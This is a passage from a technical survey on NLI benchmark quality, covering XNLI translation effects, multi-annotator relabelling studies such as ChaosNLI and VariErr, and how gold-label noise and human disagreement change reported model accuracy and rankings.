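The study then estimated how the models would have ranked without the translation errors and found almost exactly the same order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical model behind the estimate applies the same penalty for translation errors to all eight models, and all eight answered translations of the same questions. Removing the penalty raises every score by a similar amount, so the order could hardly have changed. The calculation would not show whether errors hurt some models much more than others.

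A direct comparison with native tests gives a more mixed answer. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on seven native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 for Swedish entrance and licensing exams and 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. Among 29 models there are 406 pairs, so, ignoring ties, about

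$$\frac{1 - 0.89}{2} \times 406 \approx 22$$

pairs change places in the first comparison and about 100 in the second. The translated test named the same top five models as the Swedish exams, but only three of the top five on Swedish facts.

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so we should expect some agreement between translated and native scores whatever the translated test measures. The researchers therefore checked whether translated MMLU predicts the native score better than a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language already do. It clearly did for four of the seven tests, but not for the test of Swedish facts. That test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so its local content may not fully explain the result.

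Models can also rank differently on translated and native tests. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) compared six models on MMLU questions translated into Chinese and on questions from Chinese exams. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 78% on both. DeepSeek's chat model rose from 77% on the translated questions to 85% on the native ones, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max from 73% to 85%. A developer choosing among these three by the translated test would have picked GPT-4o, which scored lowest of them on the native test. But the translated sample had only 228 questions, and the two tests cover different subjects, so the Chinese models may simply know more of the material in Chinese exams.

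Most XNLI pairs need only ordinary background knowledge, while exams depend more on local facts. Model rankings on XNLI may therefore carry over to natively written test sets better than rankings on translated exams do. The ranking of two models is most likely to change when one was built for the test language, or when one was trained on translated pairs and the other on original English.

### What parallel pairs make possible

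XNLI uses translated test sets so that scores in different languages can be compared. Separate native sets do not allow this because they can differ greatly in difficulty. RoBERTa scored 92.1% on XNLI's English development pairs but 78.7% on the English translation of the Spanish set, a drop of 13 points with no change of language. Differences that large between sets would hide most differences between languages.

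Translation also lets researchers cover a language without finding and training speakers to write hypotheses, so languages with few resources usually get a translated test set first.

Developers can keep the parallel pairs and remove some of the distortion. Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing pairs in every language, or writing them in a language other than English and translating from there, so that English isn't the only language with original text. Developers who start from English should at least have translators work on the premise and hypothesis together. For existing sets, the results from Hindi and Urdu suggest that developers should have native speakers relabel a few hundred translated pairs before copying the English labels to thousands.

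Parallel versions are useful in natively written sets too. Each SEA-NLI pair exists in English and in a regional language, so a model's two answers help show whether it lacks the language or the knowledge. XLM-R large labelled 25% of the pairs wrongly in both versions, which points to missing knowledge, and another 7% wrongly only in the regional language. It labelled a further 14% wrongly only in English, although English was presumably its best language. The filter may be responsible, since the developers ran its word-counting classifier on the English text and removed the pairs that were easiest in that version.

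## Studies that label the same sentence pairs again

When Conneau and colleagues built XNLI, they checked whether its labels still held after translation. Two bilingual annotators each labelled 100 development pairs in English and 100 different ones in French. Their answers matched the English gold label 85% of the time on the English pairs and 83% on the French ones.

Conneau and colleagues concluded that translation had preserved the relation between the sentences. With 200 judgements per language, the 2-point gap has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the true drop for French could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. This rules out damage in French as severe as in Urdu, where native speakers later matched the copied labels only 60% of the time. The check gives no information about the other thirteen languages. While reading through the corpus, Conneau and colleagues found a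 Chinese pair in which translation had changed the relation. The English hypothesis used "upright", which followed from "standing" in the premise, but the translator wrote "sitting upright".

The two annotators who scored 85% on XNLI had no training or practice pairs, while XLM-R large, which scored 89% in English, had seen 393,000 examples of how MultiNLI's workers use the three labels. The scores therefore don't show that the model is better than people. A careful expert might score higher than the annotators, or might reject some gold labels and score lower. When an annotator and a gold label differ, the annotator may have made a mistake, the label may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. One new label per pair isn't enough to tell which, so later researchers collected many labels per pair or asked annotators for their reasons.

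### Fifty ratings for each pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 short pairs from each of five English data sets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If workers disagree only because some are careless or find a pair hard, their ratings should form a single hump around one value. If they read the pair in two different ways, the ratings should form two humps. The researchers set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have several. They then checked which curve better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside.

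For most pairs, a curve with one hump was enough to describe the ratings. In 20% of pairs, a second hump held more than a fifth of the weight. Where the one-hump curve differed from the curve with extra humps, the latter usually predicted the held-out ratings better. The answer to one pair with a second hump depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and the answer to another depended on whether what a person "confesses" must be true. A second hump means that a new group of workers would probably split the same way. It doesn't prove that both answers are reasonable, since many people can make the same mistake in reading a sentence.

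Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that workers disagreed more when they saw more context. They showed workers either two single words, two sentences that differed only in those words, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most workers agreed that boating leaves open whether people are picnicking, but they split between neutral and contradiction when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. The researchers point out that longer texts are also more tiring to read, so part of the increase may be due to carelessness.

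They also compared the new ratings with the original labels by dividing the slider into three equal parts. The new workers' majority label matched MultiNLI's on 71% of the 100 pairs taken from that dataset, whereas BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, matched it on 82%. The cut-off points are arbitrary and may account for some of the gap. Still, the result fits the suspicion that a fine-tuned model learns how one pool of workers used the labels, which new workers cannot know.

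### A hundred labels for each pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 judgements per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 3,113 pairs from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets on which only three of the original five votes had agreed, plus a set of αNLI questions. Madaan and colleagues later took their extra judgements from ChaosNLI.

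Nie and colleagues expected workers to disagree on many labels, so they couldn't use agreement to spot careless ones. Instead they tested workers on pairs for which more than 95% of people had chosen the same label. About 40% of applicants failed a first test of five such pairs, and another 14% dropped out later because they missed too many. The remaining workers levelled off at around 92% accuracy on these pairs, even though they were shown the right answer after every mistake. If attentive workers miss 8% of nearly unanimous pairs, it is unsurprising that two untrained annotators reached 85% on ordinary XNLI pairs.

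| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs relabelled | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Majority label changed | 25% | 32% |
| Changed labels as a share of the full development set | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa large, accuracy on old labels | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| RoBERTa large, accuracy on new labels | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Majority of another 100 people, accuracy on old labels | 77.5% | 66% |
| Majority of another 100 people, accuracy on new labels | 94% | 86% |

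Some of the changed labels look like corrections. One SNLI premise describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original majority label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. Workers remained divided on other pairs. Half of them thought that a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise is falling to safety, and the other half thought the premise left this open.

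The last two rows of the table come from a second group of 100 workers, who labelled 200 random pairs from each set. On the MultiNLI pairs, this group's majority label matched the old label no more often than RoBERTa's did. It matched the new label far more often but still differed on 14% of the pairs, so even the majority label of 100 people is not entirely stable on pairs this contested.

To relate accuracy to agreement, Nie and colleagues measured how divided the workers were on each pair with entropy,

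$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of workers who chose label $k$. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.37 bits for the headphones pair, 1 for an even split between two labels and 1.58 for an even split among three. They sorted the pairs by entropy and tested nine models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on each group. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

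These models date from 2020, and newer ones would presumably do better on the clear pairs. But on the divided pairs, much of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose 52% of all possible workers would choose entailment and 48% neutral. In a sample of 100, the share choosing entailment has a standard error of 5 points, so neutral gets the majority about a third of the time. Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would be marked wrong on many such pairs.

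### Separating errors from defensible labels

A label's vote count does not determine whether it is correct. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether annotators still accept their own reasoning when they see it again. Three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs. They could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label.

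At least a month later, the same four people received all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation for it.

In one pair, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four later rejected this. Two chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and all four accepted this. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents, not dollars. Two other annotators accepted that explanation, but its writer did not, so contradiction also counts as an error.

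Counting each distinct label once per pair, the annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 labels, and 129 of these (14.7%) turned out to be errors. The errors included a quarter of the contradiction labels and a fifth of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral labels. Annotators usually justify a neutral label by saying that the premise doesn't mention something, which is hard to refute. The remaining 749 labels average 1.5 per pair, so removing the errors left a good deal of disagreement.

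The share of errors depends on who judges the explanations. If a label needs an explanation approved by at least two of the writer's three colleagues, only 642 labels remain and the share rises to 27%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs, or 37.6%. This figure probably counts pairs with at least one rejected explanation, because 129 wrong labels can't account for errors in 188 pairs.

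These percentages describe the new labels that four people gave to pairs chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. So none of them is the share of wrong gold labels in MultiNLI, let alone in XNLI.

### Finding errors without a second round

A second round of judging took each VariErr annotator about 15 hours, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested how well programs could find the 129 errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. One method, Datamaps, fine-tunes a small encoder on the labels and flags those to which the encoder gives a low probability during training. They also had GPT-4 rate how well each explanation supported its label.

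*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with language models in both rounds. Two Llama and two Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrote explanations for each possible label on the VariErr pairs and then scored those explanations from 0 to 1. The prompt allowed the models to decline, but they wrote explanations for all three labels on nearly every pair, whereas people had supported an average of 1.8 labels per pair.

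The table shows the number of real errors among the 100 most suspicious labels, and the average precision. Average precision is 100 if every error ranks above every correct label, and about 15 if the order is random.

| Basis of the ranking | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 | 14.7 |
| Datamaps | 24 | 22.8 |
| EVADE, best setting | 31 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4, reading the human explanations | 46 | 31.3 |
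| How many of ChaosNLI's 100 workers chose the label | 35 | 32.5 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 42 | 40.8 |
| Approvals from the writer's colleagues | 47 | 46.5 |

An editor following even the best of these rankings would check more correct labels than wrong ones. Using Datamaps to break ties in the four annotators' vote count raised average precision to 50.4, slightly above the score for the colleagues' approvals.

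Weber-Genzel and colleagues infer from the table that a few trained annotators are more useful for finding errors than a hundred crowd workers. But the comparison favours the four trained annotators, because a label that only one of them gave counts as an error after one rejection, while a label that all four gave needs four. The number of them who gave a label would therefore predict errors to some extent even if they were no better than the crowd.

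Zuo and colleagues conclude that language models often detect errors about as well as human annotators. Their ranking results don't support this, but they also ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned BERT on the VariErr labels and measured how well it predicted the crowd's labels on other ChaosNLI pairs. Removing the labels that people had marked as errors lowered BERT's F1 from 0.58 to 0.55, while removing those that the language models had marked raised it to between 0.59 and 0.64. On a second measure, the distance between BERT's probabilities and the crowd's label shares, removing the labels marked by language models never helped. The crowd's labels also contain mistakes, so a model trained on cleaner labels may match them less closely because it doesn't reproduce those mistakes.

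### One pair, two readings

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations from VariErr with those in LiveNLI, a similar set of 122 pairs that crowd workers labelled. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count 15 pairs that appear in both. The premise of one is that an author begins with some hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that these hunches were not realistic.

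The premise shows that the author had hunches and knew what would count as evidence, but not whether the hunches were any good. A reader looking for a judgement of the hunches would therefore label the pair neutral, which is the label four of the eight annotators chose.

Another reader may reason that an author who plans to study agency management probably knows something about it, and that this one has already considered how the hunches could be wrong. This reader would conclude that the hunches were most likely at least somewhat realistic, so the hypothesis is false. The other four annotators chose contradiction, and three of them gave reasons of this kind. That label is doubtful by de Marneffe's standard, which requires that it seem extremely unlikely for both texts to be true, but the reasoning is the sort of everyday inference that Manning wanted systems to make.

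The remaining annotator chose contradiction because the premise does not state that the hunches were unrealistic. That is the usual reason for choosing neutral, so this person seems to have understood the text as the first group did but interpreted the label differently. The majority label also differed between the two datasets, with three of the four LiveNLI workers choosing contradiction and three of the four VariErr annotators choosing neutral.

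### Where disagreement comes from

Hong and colleagues sorted all 3,337 explanations in the two sets into eight types, such as those that appeal to word meaning, to background knowledge or to something the premise doesn't mention. Individual annotators clearly favoured different types. One VariErr annotator pointed to missing information in 44% of explanations and inferred something from background knowledge in 14%, while another made such inferences in 30%. Among the four LiveNLI workers studied, the share of these inferences ranged from 16% to 54%.

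People often chose the same label for different types of reason, but those who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label. This link is partly built into the categories, because explaining that the premise doesn't mention something nearly always goes with neutral. Still, the results suggest that some disagreement comes from how much readers are willing to add to the text, which Zaenen and colleagues had wanted the task definition to settle.

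Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used VariErr's second round to estimate how much the approval of an explanation depends on the annotator and how much on the sentence pair. In their statistical model, a typical judge approves a typical explanation about 91% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter approves 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient approves 97%. Pairs differ nearly as much, and a typical judge's approval falls to 78% for a pair one standard deviation harder. Some judges were also consistently more likely to accept particular colleagues' explanations.

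Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr's disagreements come more from stable differences between annotators than from difficulty in identifying a single correct label. Their estimates seem to fit a mixture of both causes, and a study with four annotators can give only a rough measure of how much annotators differ. They also found that features such as sentence length and word overlap explained very little.

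The instructions given to annotators also matter. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave the same 100 English pairs to three teams of three students. One team had SNLI's guidelines, another had more detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of the labels. The researchers had already marked half of the pairs as controversial, including one whose label depends on whether a woman making a clay pot is an artist.

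| Guidelines | Agreement on clear pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short definition only | 50.8 | 38.9 |
| SNLI's | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| More detailed | 76.7 | 52.5 |

Guidelines raised agreement on both kinds of pair, but agreement remained much lower on the controversial ones. The team given only a definition rated the task easiest and had the lowest agreement, which Kalouli and colleagues take as evidence against Manning's view that annotation should feel natural. Each team had three people, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the guidelines.

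Linguists might expect annotators to disagree more over sentences with words that affect monotonicity, such as "not", "few", "most" and "only". Choi (2026) tested this in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, using a program to find such words in ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. Workers were slightly more divided on hypotheses that contained them. If one picks a hypothesis of each kind at random, the one with such a word has the higher label entropy about 64% of the time. Choi warns that the program's mistakes could account for most of this difference.

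The logical words in a hypothesis barely predict the entropy of a single pair. Dividing hypotheses into four classes by these words explained 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy, and a model with twenty such features explained 5%. On the pairs shared with VariErr, Choi found no detectable difference in the share of errors or the types of explanation. All the pairs come from a collection chosen for low agreement, which may hide a stronger effect in ordinary data. The weak effect still contrasts with results for models, since Hu and colleagues found that monotonicity was among the hardest things for XLM-R.

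### Little relabelling outside English

Studies that collect many labels per pair are nearly all in English. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings, ChaosNLI and VariErr cover only English, as does *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), which examines Choi's question using pairs that had not been selected for low agreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports 2,250 annotations of textual and visual entailment from 21 people, most of them not native speakers of English. The annotators have different first languages, but the text is apparently all in one language. Kalouli and colleagues planned to repeat their experiment in Portuguese.

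For languages other than English, such as French, Hindi and Urdu, researchers have mostly made small checks with one or a few labels per pair. These checks can show that there is a problem but not what caused it. When an Urdu speaker rejects a label copied from the English pair, the translator may have changed the meaning, or English readers may already have disagreed about the pair. Collecting about twenty labels for each version would help to distinguish these causes. If English readers agree on one label and Urdu readers on another, the likely cause is the translation. If both groups split in the same way, the likely cause is the pair itself.

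### One label or a distribution of labels

The traditional view that disagreement is noise, and that enough votes will remove it, works for pairs like the one about headphones. Suppose instead that 60% of all readers would choose entailment for a pair and 40% would choose neutral. A majority of five independent votes picks neutral 32% of the time, and a majority of a hundred does so only about 2% of the time. The extra votes make it more certain which label is more common, but 40% of readers would still choose neutral, and a test with one gold label counts a model that answers neutral as wrong.

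Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that evaluation should keep this information by comparing a model's probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. Nie and colleagues did so with the Jensen-Shannon distance. For human shares $p$, model probabilities $q$ and their average $m = (p + q)/2$, it is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}} ,$$

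which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

On the parachute pair, people split evenly between entailment and neutral, and the gold label is entailment. A model that gave probabilities of 0.94 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction would be right by the gold label, while one that gave 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 would be wrong. But the second model would be closer to the human shares, with a Jensen-Shannon distance (natural log) of 0.13, compared with 0.38 for the first.

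On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, the distance between the label shares of two groups of 100 people was 0.07. All nine models were about 0.31 from the human shares, no better than giving every label a probability of one third. RoBERTa large had the highest accuracy but was further from the human shares than the smaller BERT, which had one of the lowest accuracies. These results are unsurprising, because ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for putting all its probability on one label.

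Comparing distributions also has problems. The human shares include mistakes, as VariErr shows, and a model gets credit for reproducing them. The shares also depend on who the annotators are, as the split over the author's hunches shows, and they are expensive to collect. Nie and colleagues paid up to 5 cents per label, so 100 labels for each of XNLI's 5,010 English test pairs could cost about $25,000. Labelling the other fourteen languages would multiply that, even if qualified workers were equally easy to find.

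Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself because it reflects the variety of human values. They focus mainly on data about which chatbot answers people prefer. The argument is weaker for entailment, where people may disagree over whether swatting is forceful without holding different values. For cases that need a single decision, they suggest recording dissenting opinions alongside it, as courts do, and this suggestion also applies to entailment.

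Papers that use XNLI could simply report accuracy separately for pairs on which all five English annotators agreed and pairs on which only three did. Annotator disagreement is unlikely to explain a model's errors on the first group. The split would be less informative for the other fourteen languages, because the votes show only how clear each pair was before translation.

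## How label noise changes a reported accuracy

When a gold label is wrong, a correct answer is scored as an error, and an answer that matches the wrong label is scored as correct. The effect on reported accuracy depends on how many labels are wrong and whether models tend to make the same mistakes. This assumes for now that every pair has one true label.

### Errors that fall at random

Let $A$ be a model's true accuracy, $e$ the share of gold labels that are wrong, and $q$ the chance that a wrong answer on a mislabelled pair matches the wrong label. The model can score a point by answering correctly on a well-labelled pair, or by answering wrongly on a mislabelled pair and happening to match its label:

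$$\text{observed} = A(1-e) + (1-A)\,e\,q .$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that model errors and label errors are independent, meaning that the model is as accurate on mislabelled pairs as on the rest. With three labels, each pair has two wrong answers, so $q$ is 0.5 if the errors are spread evenly between them.

If 10% of labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 92.5% scores 0.925 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 83.6%. Solving for $A$ gives

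$$A = \frac{\text{observed} - eq}{1 - e - eq} .$$

Noise of this kind also multiplies the gaps between models by the denominator, 0.85 here, so a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.7. This makes small differences harder to detect but does not favour either model.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the same equation for any number of labels. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits after randomly changing 36% of the labels, and its accuracies on noisy and clean labels fell almost exactly on the predicted line. They also prove that evenly spread random noise is the only kind under which the best model still scores highest, whatever the data and whichever models are compared.

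Correcting a published score this way requires a good estimate of $e$. XLM-R large scores 89.1% on English XNLI. Its true accuracy would be 91.7% if 3% of the labels are wrong, 93.6% if 5% are, and 98.4% if 9.5% are. The 9.5% is the share of English labels that native speakers did not match in the check by Agrawal and colleagues.

The formula fails for Urdu, where native speakers disagreed with 40% of the labels. If the native speakers were right, a perfect model would score only 60%. XLM-R scored 74.0%, so its answers must have matched at least 35% of the wrong labels.

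### Models that repeat the wrong labels

To drop the independence assumption, let $t$ be the share of mislabelled pairs that a model answers truthfully and $w$ the share on which it repeats the wrong label. Well-labelled pairs add the same amount to both accuracies, so

$$\text{observed} - \text{true} = e\,(w - t) .$$

Here is an invented case in which 10% of the labels are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
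|---|---|---|
| Well-labelled pairs answered correctly | 95% | 92% |
| Mislabelled pairs answered truthfully | 100% | 50% |
| Mislabelled pairs where it repeats the wrong label | 0% | 50% |
| Observed accuracy | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| True accuracy | 95.5% | 87.8% |

Model A scores 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 points on the correctly labelled pairs and nothing for its correct answers on the mislabelled ones. Model B scores 0.9 × 92 = 82.8 points, plus 5 for answers that match wrong labels. Model B therefore scores 2.3 points higher on the test, although its true accuracy is 7.7 points lower.

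Label noise distorts reported accuracy seriously when models give the same wrong answers as the labels, but much less when models and annotators simply find the same pairs hard. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 2% of labels wrong and the model right on 99% of pairs, and half are hard, with 18% of labels wrong and the model right on 86%. Overall, 10% of labels are still wrong and the model is still right on 92.5% of pairs. If the model's errors are otherwise unrelated to the label errors, its reported accuracy is 84.4%, less than a point above the 83.6% that the simple formula gives.

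*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that observed accuracy is a lower bound on true accuracy if, whenever the reference label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. It also proves an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy, based on how often annotators agree. If two annotators are each right 88% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on at least 0.88² = 77% of sentence pairs, so agreement of 77% implies an average accuracy of at most about 88%. For SNLI the bound is 87.9%, or 90.4% by a more cautious calculation. One model scored 91.9%, and the paper concludes that it probably outperforms the average annotator.

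That conclusion depends on the assumption about wrong labels, which Xu and colleagues could test only on images where a program had counted the coloured shapes. Their image models had learned from correct labels, so they could not have picked up annotators' mistakes. Entailment models are trained on labels from the same kind of workers who label the test data, so the assumption is much less safe for them.

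Results from earlier sections suggest that the choice of labels can change which model scores higher. On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa large, fine-tuned for the task, beat the prompted 405-billion-parameter Llama by 3.4 points when scored against the original annotators' labels. It trailed Llama by 6.2 points when scored against the majority label of 100 new people. These pairs are unusually contested, and on the SNLI pairs RoBERTa stayed ahead with either set of labels.

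### Rankings before and after correction

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio, none of them for entailment. A program flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a set of photographs, the figure was 6%, but experts also found errors among the unflagged images, which raised the estimate to about 20%.

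Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers, but the ranking changed a lot on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels if relabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

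Part of this reversal probably comes from how the images were chosen. ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images, and an image entered this group only if workers preferred the model's suggested label to the original. ResNet-50 was therefore bound to do well on the corrected labels, where it rose from 20th to 2nd, and the closely related ResNet-18 presumably benefited too.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied data closer to entailment. In their four datasets, each text is labelled as either factually consistent or inconsistent with a source. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then reviewed the examples where the models' combined answer differed from the original label. They found label error rates of 6.2% for paraphrases, 8.1% for fact verification, 16.9% for summaries and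 21.2% for dialogue.

With two labels, a model that does not repeat a wrong label must give the true one. The equation for observed and true accuracy therefore gives how often each model repeated the wrong label on the 13.1% of examples that had one. The last column is calculated from the paper's rounded accuracies.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Wrong labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
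| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on entailment and then on these sets | 87% | 87% | about 50% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on these sets only | 76% | 73% | about 60% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73% | 83% | about 10% |

Nahum and colleagues rank nine models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a consistent text above an inconsistent one. After label correction, GPT-4 rose from third to first, and the second DeBERTa in the table fell from second to eighth. By accuracy, the DeBERTa trained on entailment data stays first, so how much the ranking changes depends on the measure.

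The method also favours GPT-4, which was one of the four models whose combined answers decided which labels the researchers reviewed. If those models and the original annotator made the same mistake, the researchers did not review the example. The true label error rates may therefore be higher than reported, and the models' corrected scores are probably too high.

A later paper, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), reports an even higher error rate, about 42.5% of the validation examples in FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems with entailment labels and translations into logical formulas. This count includes faulty formulas, so it is not the rate of wrong entailment labels. Large language models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected data.

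### Noise in the training labels

Wrong training labels change the model itself, unlike wrong test labels, which only distort its measured accuracy. Random training errors do little harm when there is enough data. If 10% of the labels are random mistakes, entailment is still by far the most common label on pairs where it is correct. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves a version of this for two labels. If the share of wrong labels is the same everywhere and below half, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also learns to predict the true ones.

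*Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) flipped 10% of the training labels in several two-label inference tasks. The accuracy of RoBERTa and two other models on the unaltered test sets did not drop dramatically.

Systematic errors do not average out. Most of SNLI's original annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music. If most workers label such pairs as entailment, a model trained on more of their labels learns the mistake more firmly, and is marked correct whenever the test labels contain the same mistake. This could easily happen on XNLI, because its English labels came from the same pool of workers as MultiNLI's.

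Noisy development pairs can be good enough for choosing a checkpoint. Toner and Storkey tested this on image data with artificial noise, stopping training based on accuracy on either noisy or clean labels. The noisy labels did about as well as the clean ones in 93% of 60 settings, including many with uneven noise. However, when they used noisy labels to choose the size of a decision tree, a simpler kind of classifier, the chosen tree's true accuracy was 18 points below that of the best tree available.

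Experiments with artificial noise can make data cleaning look easier than it is, because real labelling mistakes often look like ordinary data. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) ranks training examples for question answering by how strongly each one affects the model's prediction for that same example, since wrongly labelled examples ought to be outliers. In a sample that human experts had checked, none of the wrongly labelled examples ranked in the top 20%.

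The possible gain also depends on the amount of noise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) removed examples flagged as suspicious from general machine-learning data and retrained. This improved test accuracy in all 22 settings with noisy labels. The gain averaged 11.5 points and reached 28 to 47 points where 60% of the labels had been scrambled. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points either way. On clean data, removing the flagged examples changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

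Gains on entailment data have been smaller. Nahum and colleagues removed training examples or reversed their labels when language models confidently predicted a different label, which improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. Reversing labels worked better than removing examples when the language models' predictions had very high confidence, probably because it kept more data. Doing either to random examples did not help.

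Zuo and colleagues also ran their cleaning experiment on the VariErr labels with RoBERTa, and the results resembled BERT's. Removing the labels that annotators had rejected lowered RoBERTa's F1 from 0.625 to 0.613, but removing those that language models had rejected raised it to between 0.629 and 0.676. RoBERTa's probabilities moved closer to the crowd's label shares in only one of twelve versions of the experiment, so the cleaning improved its choice of label more than its estimate of those shares.

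*Similarity between Units of Natural Language* describes a part of SNLI relabelled so that stereotyped inferences count as wrong. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the new labels raised its accuracy on the relabelled test from 81.48% to 81.85% and lowered it on the original labels from 91.85% to 91.48%. All four figures fit a test of 270 pairs, in which case each change is a single answer. The 10-point gap between the original and new labels before this fine-tuning is more informative. RoBERTa had evidently learned many of the stereotyped inferences already.

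### When readers disagree

The calculations so far assume one true label per pair. Suppose instead that 60% of readers choose entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction, and that all three answers are defensible. If the gold label comes from one randomly chosen reader, a model that answers entailment matches it 60% of the time, and no other answer does better. For a test of $N$ pairs, where $p_{nk}$ is the share of readers who choose label $k$ for pair $n$, the highest expected accuracy is

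$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k p_{nk} .$$

If the most common label gets 95% of annotators' votes on 70% of pairs, and 60% of votes on the other 30%, as in the example, the accuracy ceiling is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

Taking the majority of five votes raises the ceiling. On the divided pair, entailment gets at least three votes 68.3% of the time, neutral 16.3% and contradiction 0.9%. The other 14.6% of the time, no label has a majority, and a test set normally leaves such pairs out. Among the pairs that keep a gold label, answering entailment is right 68.3 / 85.4 = 80% of the time. The ceiling for the whole test rises to about 94.5%. On a pair that splits evenly between two labels, the ceiling stays at 50% even with five votes.

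Researchers have to estimate these shares from a few votes, which makes the ceiling look too high. When readers split evenly between two labels, the larger group among five voters averages 69% of the votes, not 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a similar bias in emotion data, for a ceiling derived from the entropy of the labels.

Artetxe and colleagues found that XNLI's gold label is the one the writer was asked to write a hypothesis for, which suggests using the lower, single-reader ceiling. But the wording of a hypothesis often reveals the intended label, so a model can match that label more often than any reader would, and a score above that ceiling may be a sign of artefacts.

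### Error rates that vary by pair and by person

A single error rate also hides large differences between pairs and annotators. Chew and colleagues estimated these for VariErr, whose four annotators labelled each pair and later reviewed their own explanations. Their measurement-error model gives the probability $P$ of a labelling error as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + b_j + r_i + s_t ,$$

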